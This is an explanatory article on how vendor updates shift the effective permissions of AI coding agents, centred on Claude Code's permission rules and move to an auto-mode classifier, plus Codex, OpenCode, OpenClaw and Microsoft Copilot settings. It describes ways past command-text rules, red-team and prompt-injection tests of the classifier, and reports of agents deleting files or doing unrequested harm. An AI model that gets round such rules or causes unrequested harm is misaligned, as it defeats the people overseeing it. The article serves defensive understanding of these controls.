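# How software updates change the security settings of AI agents, and how to check them

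## How settings control what an AI agent may do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by reading and editing files, running commands, fetching web pages and calling other programs. The people who deploy agents usually limit them through settings, kept in a file or an admin console, that determine which commands need a person's approval, which files the agent may not open, and which tools and websites it may use. Such a limit is called a configuration-based control. A weakness of these controls is that the same file can permit more or less after an update, because the vendor of the agent software also writes the code that reads the settings and often replaces that code.

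Agents can do real damage when the limits on them fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, the agent did actual harm, such as wiping a whole drive or destroying documents that had no backup. The software that surrounds the model and applies the limits played a part in 218 of the reported cases, and the model itself in 168 (some involved both). Perhaps few of these cases had anything to do with updates, but they show how much depends on that software.

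### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its input. A second program, the agent client, checks the call, passes it to the computer and returns the result to the model, which then issues its next call. Zhong and colleagues, who call this program a "harness", note that a session can include hundreds of these rounds. Settings take effect in the client because every tool call goes through it.

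Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, will serve as the main example. Suppose a developer keeps these five lines in her personal settings file:

```json
{ "permissions": {
  "allow": ["Bash(npm test)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
  "deny":  ["Read(./secrets/**)", "WebFetch"]
} }
```

The `Bash` tool runs shell commands, `Read` opens files, and `WebFetch` retrieves web pages. An allow rule lets a matching action run without confirmation, an ask rule makes the client stop for confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the action. Suppose the model requests the command `timeout 30 npm test && git push origin main`, which runs the project's tests and, if they pass, sends the code to a shared repository.

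Anthropic documents six steps for such a call. The client first runs any hooks, which are scripts the customer has registered to inspect calls. A hook can reject the call, but the client still checks the deny and ask rules if the hook approves it. The client then checks the deny rules, and none matches. For the ask rules, it ignores the harmless wrapper `timeout 30`, splits the command at `&&` and compares each part separately. The second part matches `Bash(git push *)`, so the developer sees a prompt.

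If the model had requested only `timeout 30 npm test`, the call would have reached the fourth step, which applies the session's permission mode, a general setting for how much approval the client requires. The fifth step checks the allow rules, where `Bash(npm test)` would approve the command. A call that is still neither approved nor denied goes to a person or, if a developer has built the agent into another application, to a function in that application. The client runs an approved command with the user's privileges, sometimes inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces.

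### Modes, rules and their order

The permission mode matters most for calls that no rule mentions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, in Manual mode the agent stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. The mode `acceptEdits` allows edits inside the working directory without a prompt, while `plan` normally blocks edits until the person approves a plan. `dontAsk` refuses any call that would otherwise prompt the person. `bypassPermissions` removes nearly all prompts, although deny rules still block calls. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. If the customer has not chosen a mode, the client starts in its built-in default.

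Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. More specific rules get no priority. Anthropic explains that a deny rule for `aws *` blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command. A deny rule that consists of only a tool's name hides the tool from the model.

Shell rules match the text of a command, so `Bash(git push *)` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which also pushes code. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Zhong and colleagues count 52 reports in which a filter on command text missed what the command would do, and 77 in which the shell could be used to bypass a rule on a built-in tool. How much a shell rule covers therefore depends on how many ways of writing a command the client's code recognises, and the vendor can add or remove some in any release.

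Other products interpret the same three kinds of rule differently, so what a rule permits depends on which program evaluates it. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the last matching rule applies, according to its *Permissions* page. Docker's agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions* page. If one rule allows `git *` and another asks before `git push *`, Claude Code asks before a push, while Docker's agent pushes without asking because it checks the allow rule first. OpenCode follows whichever rule comes later in the file. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the strictest matching rule applies, but "allow" means that the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt, according to OpenAI.

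Default settings also differ between agents. OpenCode gives every agent a base policy whose first line allows every action on every resource, followed by a rule that requires the user's approval for files that commonly hold passwords. By default, Codex can write only to the current workspace and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page. Zhong and colleagues compared six clients and found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before writing to project files, whereas Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. Their table lists OpenCode as asking before its file tools access anything outside the project, but OpenCode's current default allows that access.

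### Layers of settings

Settings also come from several places at once. Anthropic ranks five for Claude Code, from strongest to weakest:

1. managed settings, which an organisation imposes on all its users;
2. settings given on the command line for one session;
3. a personal file for one project;
4. a file that the project's team shares;
5. the user's own file for all projects.

When two layers give different values for the same setting, the value from the higher layer applies. Most lists are instead merged across layers, so a deny rule from any layer takes effect and an allow rule in another layer cannot override it. According to Anthropic's *managed settings* page, a few security-sensitive settings are exceptions to the ranking, and a stricter value from a lower layer still applies.

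The layer a rule is in can also change which folder the rule applies to. In a project's shared file, `Read(/secrets/**)` blocks the agent from reading the project's `secrets` folder. In the user's own file, the same line blocks a `secrets` folder inside `~/.claude`, the client's configuration directory, and leaves the project's folder open.

OpenCode layers its rules differently. The client appends an agent's own rules after the global ones, and the last matching rule applies, so an agent's allow rule can override a global deny rule. For this reason, OpenCode offers organisations a separate list of policies that can only forbid actions. For Codex, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* page distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which are only starting values that Codex applies at each launch and users can change during the session.

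### The effective policy

What the agent can actually do, once all these parts have combined, is the effective policy. In symbols:

E = f_v(c, d_v, s, e)

E assigns an outcome to every action the model might request: run it, ask a person, refer it to a classifier, or block it. The inputs are these:

- c is the customer's pinned settings, the values and rules that somebody has written down explicitly.
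- d_v is the set of defaults in version v of the client.
- s is the set of switches on the vendor's servers.
- e is the environment, which includes the operating system, the environment variables and the type of account.

The function f_v is the evaluation code of version v: everything that parses commands, matches rules and puts the checks in order.

The customer fully controls only c, so E can change while c stays the same. A new version replaces f_v and may replace d_v. A server-side change alters s without a new version. For example, Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers, and sessions that would have started in auto mode then start in Manual. The environment can also affect E. Before version 2.1.302, unattended runs of Claude Code could start in auto mode if they did not fetch feature flags (switches that the vendor sends to the client). One way to stop the fetching was to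 set a variable that turns off telemetry, so a privacy choice could affect who reviewed the agent's commands. In Codex, a managed ban on reading certain files covers both shell commands and file tools, except on native Windows, where it covers only file tools.

Pinning helps only partly. If c supplied a value for every setting that f_v reads, changes to the defaults in d_v would have no effect. But an update could still change the code, and a later version may read settings that did not exist when the customer wrote c. For those settings, only the vendor's default can apply.

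### One file under two versions

The developer's five lines serve as an example for comparing the last Claude Code release before 2.1.228 with release 2.1.283, on an account where auto mode is available. She has not changed the file and has never chosen a permission mode.

| Action the model requests | Before 2.1.228 | 2.1.283 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `npm test` | runs | runs | nothing |
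| Run `git push origin main` | asks | asks | nothing |
| Open `secrets/key.txt` with the Read tool | blocks | blocks | nothing |
| Edit `src/app.js` | asks | runs | default |
| Run `make build` | asks | classifier decides | default |
| Create `secrets/new.txt` with the Write tool | asks | blocks | enforcement |
| Run `wc -l < secrets/key.txt` | Read rule does not apply | blocks | enforcement |
| Read an artifact (a page the agent's tools publish on claude.ai) | blocks | WebFetch rule does not apply | enforcement |

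These outcomes are inferred from Anthropic's documentation, and only running both versions would confirm them. Five of the eight differ between versions. The edit and the build no longer wait for the developer because the built-in starting mode changed from Manual to auto, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes. The other three differ because the code now applies her rules to different actions. Her Read rule now blocks the Write tool and files that a command reads through `<`, and her WebFetch rule no longer applies to artifacts. She would probably welcome the change to the Read rule but might not welcome the change to the WebFetch rule.

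A sixth line, `"defaultMode": "default"`, would pin Manual mode, which is still named `default` in the file, and bring back the prompts for the edit and the build. It would not change the other three rows.

### Four causes of a changed outcome

There are four possible causes when an agent does something that used to need approval. They all look the same to the user, but the right fix depends on the cause.

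When an update changes a default, it changes d_v. This affects only customers who left the setting open. They can undo the change by writing the old value into their file, as long as the vendor still supports that value.

A change in enforcement is a change in f_v, and it affects even customers who pinned everything. Some of these changes make enforcement stricter, as when Anthropic released a version that made deny rules for shell commands match even when the command sits behind a wrapper such as `sudo` or `env`, and stopped an allow rule for the search program `find` from approving searches that delete files. Other changes loosen enforcement. Claude Code can load add-ons called mods, and Anthropic changed the client so that a mod's own tool calls raise no prompt, even where the user has written an ask rule. Deny rules still apply to those calls, so a customer who relied on the ask rule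 would have to replace it with a deny rule or remove the mod.

New functions add actions that the customer's existing rules don't cover. Codex administrators can switch off named features, such as the agent's use of a browser or of the whole computer, but OpenAI treats any feature missing from the policy as allowed, subject to general availability. A feature released after the administrator wrote the policy is therefore allowed by default. OpenCode lets plugins define new kinds of action, and its base policy allows them from the start because it allows everything.

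The fourth cause is configuration drift, a growing gap between a system's intended settings and its actual ones. Here c itself changes, without any action by the vendor. Much drift comes from ordinary use. When a developer answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves an allow rule that applies to all later sessions in that repository, and one approval of a compound command can save up to five rules. A few months of hurried approvals can leave a settings file far more permissive than the one the team agreed on. OpenAI advises administrators to compare local files with the managed policy from time to time.

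That comparison is worth making because it detects drift, but it cannot detect the other three causes, which leave the customer's file unchanged.

### Changes in the model's behaviour

Unlike a new client, a new model can change only which actions the agent requests, not E. For example, it may push code more often than its predecessor or stop opening password files. Anthropic states that the client, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt affect only what the model attempts, and the model doesn't always follow them. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model failed to follow a user's instructions, and in 28 of those the instruction had dropped out of the model's working context during a long session. If an agent stops opening a file covered by a deny rule, the model may simply no longer request it, so this isn't evidence that the rule works.

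Auto mode makes this distinction less clear because its classifier is itself a model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default. The classifier's verdicts are part of E, so a different classifier can change what the client permits even if every rule stays the same. The working model can matter too, since a session starts in Manual if auto mode does not support its model. The classifier also considers limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript at each check and loses them if the client has removed them while condensing the transcript. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

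## Updates that change a default or replace a setting

An agent client looks up each setting in a fixed order, and that order determines which customers a new default affects. When a customer opens Claude Code in a terminal, the client takes the starting permission mode from a command-line flag if she gave one. If not, it uses `defaultMode` from the settings files, or the default built into that version if `defaultMode` isn't set, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. An update that changes the built-in default therefore changes the starting mode for customers who never chose one, but not for those who pinned a mode in a settings file.

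An update can also stop applying a value that a customer set explicitly. If a new version stops reading a setting, the old line stays in the file, but the client ignores it and uses the default. For example, Claude Code 2.1.207, from July 2026, stopped reading the `autoMode` block in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a developer's personal file for one project. The block customises auto mode's classifier and can hold exceptions or extra prohibitions. Anthropic told users to move it to their personal file for all projects. The likely reason for the change is that the first file sits inside the repository, where a downloaded project could use it to loosen the classifier. But any prohibitions that developers had added there also stopped applying until they moved them.

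Some settings that pin a model fail even though the client still reads them. Since 2 October 2026, if customers use one particular variable to choose Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 for the classifier that runs in the client, the classifier ignores it and uses Sonnet 5. On 9 November, Anthropic replaced saved selections of Fable 5.1 with a general `fable` entry, which selects the newer Fable 5.2. The change took effect immediately on individual plans, but on Team and Enterprise plans it needed the organisation's consent. Customers who noticed the change could switch back.

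A pinned mode can also fail to apply because it is set in the wrong file. A project's shared file cannot start a session in auto mode, so the client ignores the value `auto` there. According to the September 2026 edition of Anthropic's documentation, the client then uses the built-in default and skips the developer's own file. Suppose a developer has pinned Manual mode in her own file and opens a project whose shared file sets the mode to `auto`. While the built-in default was Manual, she got the mode she wanted. Once the default became auto, the same two files would start her in auto mode.

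### Claude Code's move to auto mode

Anthropic first released auto mode as an optional research preview for Team customers, and developers had to enable it with a flag before they could select it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In the first week of June 2026, the company extended it to Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry, the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services that host Claude models (Anthropic, *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026*, 2026). Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) reports that a month later customers on Bedrock and Vertex no longer had to opt in. Until then, a session with no configured mode still started in Manual.

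On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default. The change came in stages:

| Sessions with no configured mode | Start in auto mode from |
|---|---|
| Interactive, on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | 14 August 2026 |
| Interactive, on cloud providers or with telemetry off | 25 September 2026 |
| Interactive, on every remaining plan, including Enterprise and API accounts | 28 September 2026 |
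| Unattended, on cloud providers or with telemetry off | 29 September to 16 October 2026 |

The August date applied only to clients running version 2.1.228 or later, or 2.1.233 or later on native Windows. Anthropic also exempted the first session after an upgrade to a version with the new default, so that session normally started in Manual. A developer who saw Manual in that session would have been wrong to expect it in the next one.

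The last row describes a change that tightened a default after an earlier change had loosened it. In Manual mode, the client refuses calls that need a person's approval during an unattended run, because nobody is there to give it. For 17 days, some unattended runs started in auto mode instead, where a classifier could approve those calls. Anthropic then restored Manual as the starting mode for these runs, but a script can still select auto mode with a flag.

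Anthropic did not override defaults that users or administrators had already set. If a user's own settings file set another mode, the client showed a prompt once offering to switch, and kept the existing setting if the user declined. Defaults that administrators had set through managed settings stayed in force, with no prompt. Users who had not set a default saw a notice at the top of their first auto mode session in the terminal, or a card in VS Code that stayed until they dismissed it.

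However, a pinned default sets only the starting mode. Users can still switch to auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab or, since version 2.1.247, by choosing "Yes, and switch to auto mode" at the prompt for a shell command. An organisation that wants a person to review commands throughout a session therefore needs the `disableAutoMode` setting, which removes the mode. Since version 2.1.251, a running session also leaves auto mode when an administrator sends that setting, according to the November edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. VS Code needs a separate pinned default because the extension does not read a project's settings when it picks the starting mode.

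The new default changes ordinary work for customers who have not written rules. The classifier normally allows the agent to change files in the working directory, install the packages a project declares, and push to the repository in use, including its main branch. It normally blocks production deployments, commands that would discard uncommitted work, and force pushes, which overwrite shared history. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the client returns to manual approval. Teams that used the prompt before each push as their review step lose that step unless they write an ask rule.

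### Allow rules that stop applying in auto mode

The same change makes Claude Code stricter for some customers. An allow rule such as `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python program without approval, and a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. In auto mode, the client suspends allow rules this broad because commands matching them would otherwise bypass the classifier. It does not edit the settings file, and the rules work again when the user leaves auto mode. Ask rules, deny rules and narrower allow rules still apply before the classifier.

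Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for the shell. The company counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed a whole interpreter, such as Python or Node. For these users, the new default adds a check they had given up, but their file edits need less approval than before.

The new default has little effect on users who had already switched off most checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, which a user has to choose explicitly through a flag or a setting. The update left that choice in place, so Anthropic could only ask those users to switch.

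### After the October notice

On 22 October Anthropic added an update to its August announcement, saying that auto mode would become the default in "most Claude apps" on Pro, Max and Team plans during the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organisations. Below that update, the announcement still described auto mode in Claude Code as opt-in for Enterprise customers and API accounts.

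That description was out of date. The changelog entry of 28 September had already extended the new default to interactive sessions "on every plan and provider", and Anthropic's documentation from November gives the same rule. The October promise may apply only to the company's other apps, in which case it is consistent with the changelog. But an Enterprise administrator who read only the announcement would have concluded that nothing had changed in Claude Code, when the default had changed 24 days earlier. Anthropic had also promised in August to notify Enterprise administrators before the switch in Claude Code, but the changelog entry doesn't mention any notice.

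Anthropic later changed how auto mode checks calls, a job its own servers had by then taken over from the client's built-in classifier for many sessions. Since 6 November, if telemetry or feature flags are off and the server cannot check a call, the client asks the user or denies the call instead of falling back on that classifier. Anthropic exempted Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry, and other customers can restore the fallback with an environment variable. Customers who had turned telemetry off for privacy therefore got the new starting mode on 25 September and a stricter version of it six weeks later.

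### The evidence for auto mode

Anthropic's case starts with how often users approve prompts. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of them in March 2026, and describes "approval fatigue", the loss of attention after many routine questions. By August the figure was 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more carefully. These figures do not show that users miss dangerous commands. Nearly all the prompts may have concerned safe commands, as Anthropic concedes, and people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

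In one experiment, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that everyone should have refused. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers refused in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

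The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers caught only 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and that 110 got past both. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Testers also became less attentive as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

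This is the strongest evidence for the change, because person and classifier judged the same commands, but it may not predict the results for a particular team. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose. The planted commands were plainly dangerous, so the results don't show how either reviewer handles a command that is harmful only in context. Anthropic also doesn't report the experiment's false alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 planted commands. At Gusto, a software company and customer, about 10% of sessions from mid-May onwards had at least one block. This suggests that the classifier lets most work through, but the figure does not separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

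Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that an internal safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Unrequested harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

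These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often the system flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm per session would be higher in auto mode. Users also chose their own modes, since auto mode was not yet the default, and may have picked auto for safer tasks. Outsiders can't check either possibility because both the grader and the data belong to Anthropic. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but supports it less strongly than the size of the gap suggests.

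Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. In a two-week pilot, its staff inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and passed the successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public, and Apollo tested it with a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

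That result shows that the repairs also worked on attacks Anthropic had not studied. But the 7% includes the first set, so the rate on unfamiliar attacks alone may be higher. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to get through. The pilot also can't show whether auto mode does better than manual approval, because no people reviewed the attacks.

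The last test covered indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or other material it will read. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each with software current on 17 July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode, where a model reviews actions as in auto mode.

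The results for the same Claude models with nearly all checks removed are more relevant to the question of the default. Attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average, or about two successes if each of the three models faced all 720. The models resisted almost every attack by themselves, so auto mode could add very little in this test. Zero successes also don't prove that the rate is zero, especially when every scenario appears ten times. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with Codex is weakened because OpenAI replaced its Auto-review the week before publication.

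Independent criticism is more about making auto mode the default than about the mode itself. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, says he had switched to auto mode in June, knowing what he was turning on and accepting the consequences, but argues that a default also applies to people who never thought about the question. He recommends configuring the mode deliberately.

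His objection holds even if all of Anthropic's figures are right. Based on the experiment, an average user who clicks through prompts is probably safer with auto mode. The experiment does not show that auto mode helps a team with careful reviewers and a few exact rules, but such a team lost its prompts on the same date if it had relied on the old default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

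### Microsoft's switches for outside models

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, has a setting that controls which companies' models may process a customer's documents. In September 2025 Microsoft let administrators opt in to Anthropic's models. *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, reports that Microsoft's data processing terms, audit commitments and promises about where data would stay did not apply to that use. Administrators who opted in accepted Anthropic's separate terms.

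Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data under Microsoft's contracts, and replaced the switch. The new switch appeared on 8 December 2025 and took effect on 7 January 2026. It was on by default for most commercial customers but off in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), because Anthropic's processing falls outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within Europe. The switch was not available in government clouds.

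| Old opt-in switch | New switch, most commercial customers | New switch, EU, EFTA and UK |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | off |
| left off | on | off |

The two rows have the same values, so the earlier choice did not affect the new setting. European administrators who had opted in had to do so again. Elsewhere, the new switch was on unless an administrator acted, even if the organisation had left the old one off. An opt-in switch cannot record a refusal, because it is off both when somebody has decided against the models and when nobody has opened the page.

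Microsoft had good reason to ask the European administrators again, because they had agreed to one contract and would now be using the models under another. Office 365 for IT Pros considers the renewed question reasonable, although it criticises how Microsoft handled the introduction. Microsoft could have asked customers elsewhere for the same reason, but it relied on the stronger protections in the new contract and on a 30-day period in which administrators could turn the models off.

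On 3 April 2026, Microsoft announced another setting for Europe in *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026). It covered only those three programs and would be on from 4 May unless an administrator turned it off. It changed nothing for customers whose general switch was already on. Where the general switch was off, Anthropic's models would process content in Excel and PowerPoint outside the EU Data Boundary, with Word to follow in the summer. Microsoft said it would store no customer data outside the boundary. An administrator who had left the general switch off in January to keep processing inside the boundary had to find and turn off the second setting too.

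A notice of 30 April appears to contradict this. Microsoft (2026) announced that Anthropic's models would be available for editing Word documents from mid-May, off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK and on by default elsewhere. However, the instructions in the two notices seem to concern different settings. Those in the 30 April notice are for the general subprocessor switch, which was off in Europe, while those in the earlier notice are for the setting for individual programs, which did not yet cover Word. A European customer who received both notices and changed nothing would therefore have had the models on in Excel and PowerPoint in late May, but off in Word and in features such as Copilot's research agent.

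It is less certain whether the models were on or off in Word once the separate setting covered it, because the first notice implies they were on and the second implies they were off. Microsoft's documentation doesn't settle this. According to Microsoft, the separate setting is on by default for European customers that joined after 25 March 2026, and older customers must look up their own default in the notices they received. Microsoft also warns that the models are unavailable to any customer that has not enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor. Taken literally, this would leave the separate setting with no effect. Administrators can resolve this only by checking their own console and trying the feature in each program.

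Microsoft's switch for models that OpenAI runs on its own servers shows that a setting can be off without the customer having opted out. The switch appeared on 9 July 2026, turned off by default. Administrators had 15 days to opt out by selecting "No users". On 24 July, Microsoft would turn the switch on for every eligible customer whose administrator had not done so, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026). An administrator who saw the setting off on 10 July and left it alone had not opted out, because "off" was still Microsoft's default rather than a value the customer had chosen.

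The switch covers less than its name suggests. Copilot already used OpenAI models that Microsoft runs itself, and those stay available after an administrator selects "No users". To find out where documents go, a customer needs to know who operates the model as well as who made it.

### Defaults that became stricter

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps. Release 2026.2.24, from February 2026, tightened several defaults, including one for its sandbox, which uses Docker to run software in isolated containers. Previously, an operator could configure the agent's container to share another container's network, which let the agent reach services meant only for that other container. OpenClaw now blocks this unless the operator adds a second setting, whose name begins with `dangerously`.

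This tightening overrode a pinned value, because operators who used the shared network had set it explicitly. The line stayed in the configuration file but no longer had any effect. Exempting explicit values would have protected nobody, since the risk existed only on machines where someone had configured the shared network. A vendor can't close this kind of hole if it respects every pinned setting.

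The other changes affected operators who had left the defaults in place. OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a background run that the agent performs at intervals, used to send its results to the last conversation by default. The new default keeps them inside the program. This stopped private output from appearing in chats, but operators who relied on those messages as alerts would have stopped getting them. OpenClaw also trusts a short list of simple command-line programs, and it now accepts them only from two system directories. Programs installed with a package manager such as Homebrew need an explicit setting. The release notes describe no exemption from either change for existing installations.

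Six months later the developers took another approach in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, which lets each session have its own permission mode, from read-only to full access. In the release notes they call the new controls "nonretroactive", meaning that existing sessions without a mode keep the previous global policy. This avoids breaking work in progress but leaves two policies on one machine. Until somebody gives an old session a mode, it may allow what a new one blocks. The same release retired the older settings for command approval and added a migration path through Doctor, OpenClaw's repair tool. An operator who runs the migration keeps the earlier choice in a new form, an option that Microsoft's replacement switch did not offer.

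The August release also contained a default in the other direction. When a machine on a private network asks to join the installation, OpenClaw can now approve it automatically after checking its identity through SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins. This is on by default, so operators who want a person to approve every machine have to turn it off. Automatic enrolment of browsers stays off until somebody enables it.

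### Whether the changes were silent

Critics of changed defaults often call them silent. The word fits if nobody responsible for the setting could have learned of the change before it took effect. By that test most of these changes were not silent, but the time and the audience differed a great deal:

| Change | First notice | In effect | Days to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team | 7 August | 14 August | 7 |
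| Auto mode on Enterprise plans and API accounts | 7 August, without a date | 28 September | unclear |
| Auto mode in some unattended runs | 29 September | 29 September | 0 |
| General Copilot switch for Anthropic models | 8 December | 7 January | 30 |
| Separate setting for Excel and PowerPoint | 3 April | 4 May | 31 |
| Copilot switch for OpenAI-operated models | 9 July | 24 July | 15 |
| OpenClaw's stricter defaults | with the release | on installation | set by the operator |

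The change to unattended runs comes closest to a silent one. Anthropic announced it in one line of a long changelog on the day it took effect, and a notice also appears at the top of a first session, but in an unattended run nobody is there to see it. Anthropic announced the 16 October reversal in the same way. The notice about the retired location for `autoMode` was also a single line, in a release that Classmethod described as mostly stability improvements and bug fixes.

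The August announcement gave Enterprise customers the direction of the change and a rough time, "in the coming month", but no exact date for administrators to act on. Their developers saw a notice when the mode changed, but the administrator responsible for the policy might not use the client and would then have depended on the promised email.

Microsoft gave the longest notice and addressed it to administrators. Users learned of the change mainly from labels in Copilot that show when a Claude model is in use. The notices can also change. Microsoft revised the one about OpenAI's models on 14 July, ten days before the deadline. Its message centre displays only the current version, so an organisation that wants to prove what it knew, and when, has to keep its own copy.

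OpenClaw's operators could in principle read the release notes before installing an update. The February notes listed the network restriction in a section for breaking changes. The new heartbeat default and the shorter list of trusted directories were further down, among dozens of bug fixes.

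## Updates that change how an existing rule is enforced

An update can change how the client enforces a rule in four ways, even if the rule is pinned. The new version may skip the rule because it treats the rule as invalid or doesn't recognise a name in it. It may match the rule to fewer or more actions than before. It may load the rule after the agent has started work, or it may let another layer of settings override the rule. Some of these changes are faults and others are decisions by the vendor.

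### The Copilot fault CW1226324

Microsoft 365 lets an organisation put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on emails and documents. An administrator can then write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with a given label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails even in organisations where such a policy was in force. The fault, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, affected Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, and the policy seems to have worked in the other folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

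After the fix reached its account, Office 365 for IT Pros tested the policy by sending a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which draws on Microsoft's alerts to customers, and TechInformed supply most of the remaining timeline:

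| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the fault |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues an alert, finds a "code issue" within three hours and starts to deploy a fix |
| 10 February | Microsoft says the fix is still spreading; around this date it also moves the start of the incident back to 21 January |
| 18 February | BleepingComputer's report makes the fault widely known; Microsoft says it is contacting some affected users |
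| 20 February | Microsoft says the fix has reached most affected environments |

Microsoft issued an alert 13 days after customers first reported the fault. The alert said that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages" but did not mention a DLP policy, which The Stack suggests may be why it attracted little attention for two weeks. Office 365 for IT Pros, which writes about these products for administrators, learned of the fault from a reader's comment, although its own account was on the affected list. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for health workers in England, according to TahawulTech. The NHS said that the fault had not exposed patient information.

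In its alert, Microsoft blamed the code. It told the press, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" and that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. It also said that a "configuration update" had fixed the problem. These statements can all be true, since Copilot was answering the person whose mailbox it had read, and nobody had edited the policies. But the DLP rule was meant to keep labelled text away from Copilot, whoever was asking, and it had failed to do so. The text may also have included other people's words, since TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in these folders, including incoming messages.

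During the incident, Microsoft did not disclose whether a change had introduced the fault or, if so, which one. Office 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident report to answer this. The start date of 21 January doesn't settle the question because, as The Stack points out, it could be the day an update broke the policy or only the day of the first complaints. In the second case, the fault may have been much older. CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft had been extending Copilot Chat to business customers since September 2025. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* reports that Microsoft had also not said how many organisations were affected.

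Microsoft was more open about another Copilot fault, which caused errors and delays for about three hours on 3 February. It named a recent configuration change as the cause and promised to find out why its tests had missed the problem (*MO1226532*, 2026). CW1226324 is good evidence that a correct policy can go unenforced, but without a similar account from Microsoft, it is weak evidence that an update caused the failure.

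Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how vulnerable such protections are, in a post titled *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that "nothing can protect your data from code changes", intentional or not, when a provider runs the software for many customers. He suggested that worried customers look into supplying their own encryption keys. This probably would not have helped here, because Copilot read emails that the user could already open.

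### Claude Code's record of repairs

Outsiders can learn more about enforcement faults in Claude Code, because Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists many repairs by version. The table combines it with published advisories:

| Repaired in | What the customer could expect | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.120 | A deny rule covers a file that the agent reaches through a link | matched too little |
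| 2.1.7 | The same | matched too little |
| 2.1.74 | A user's allow rule cannot cancel an organisation's ask rule | another layer overrode it |
| 2.1.101 | One unknown hook name does not disable the other settings | client skipped the file |
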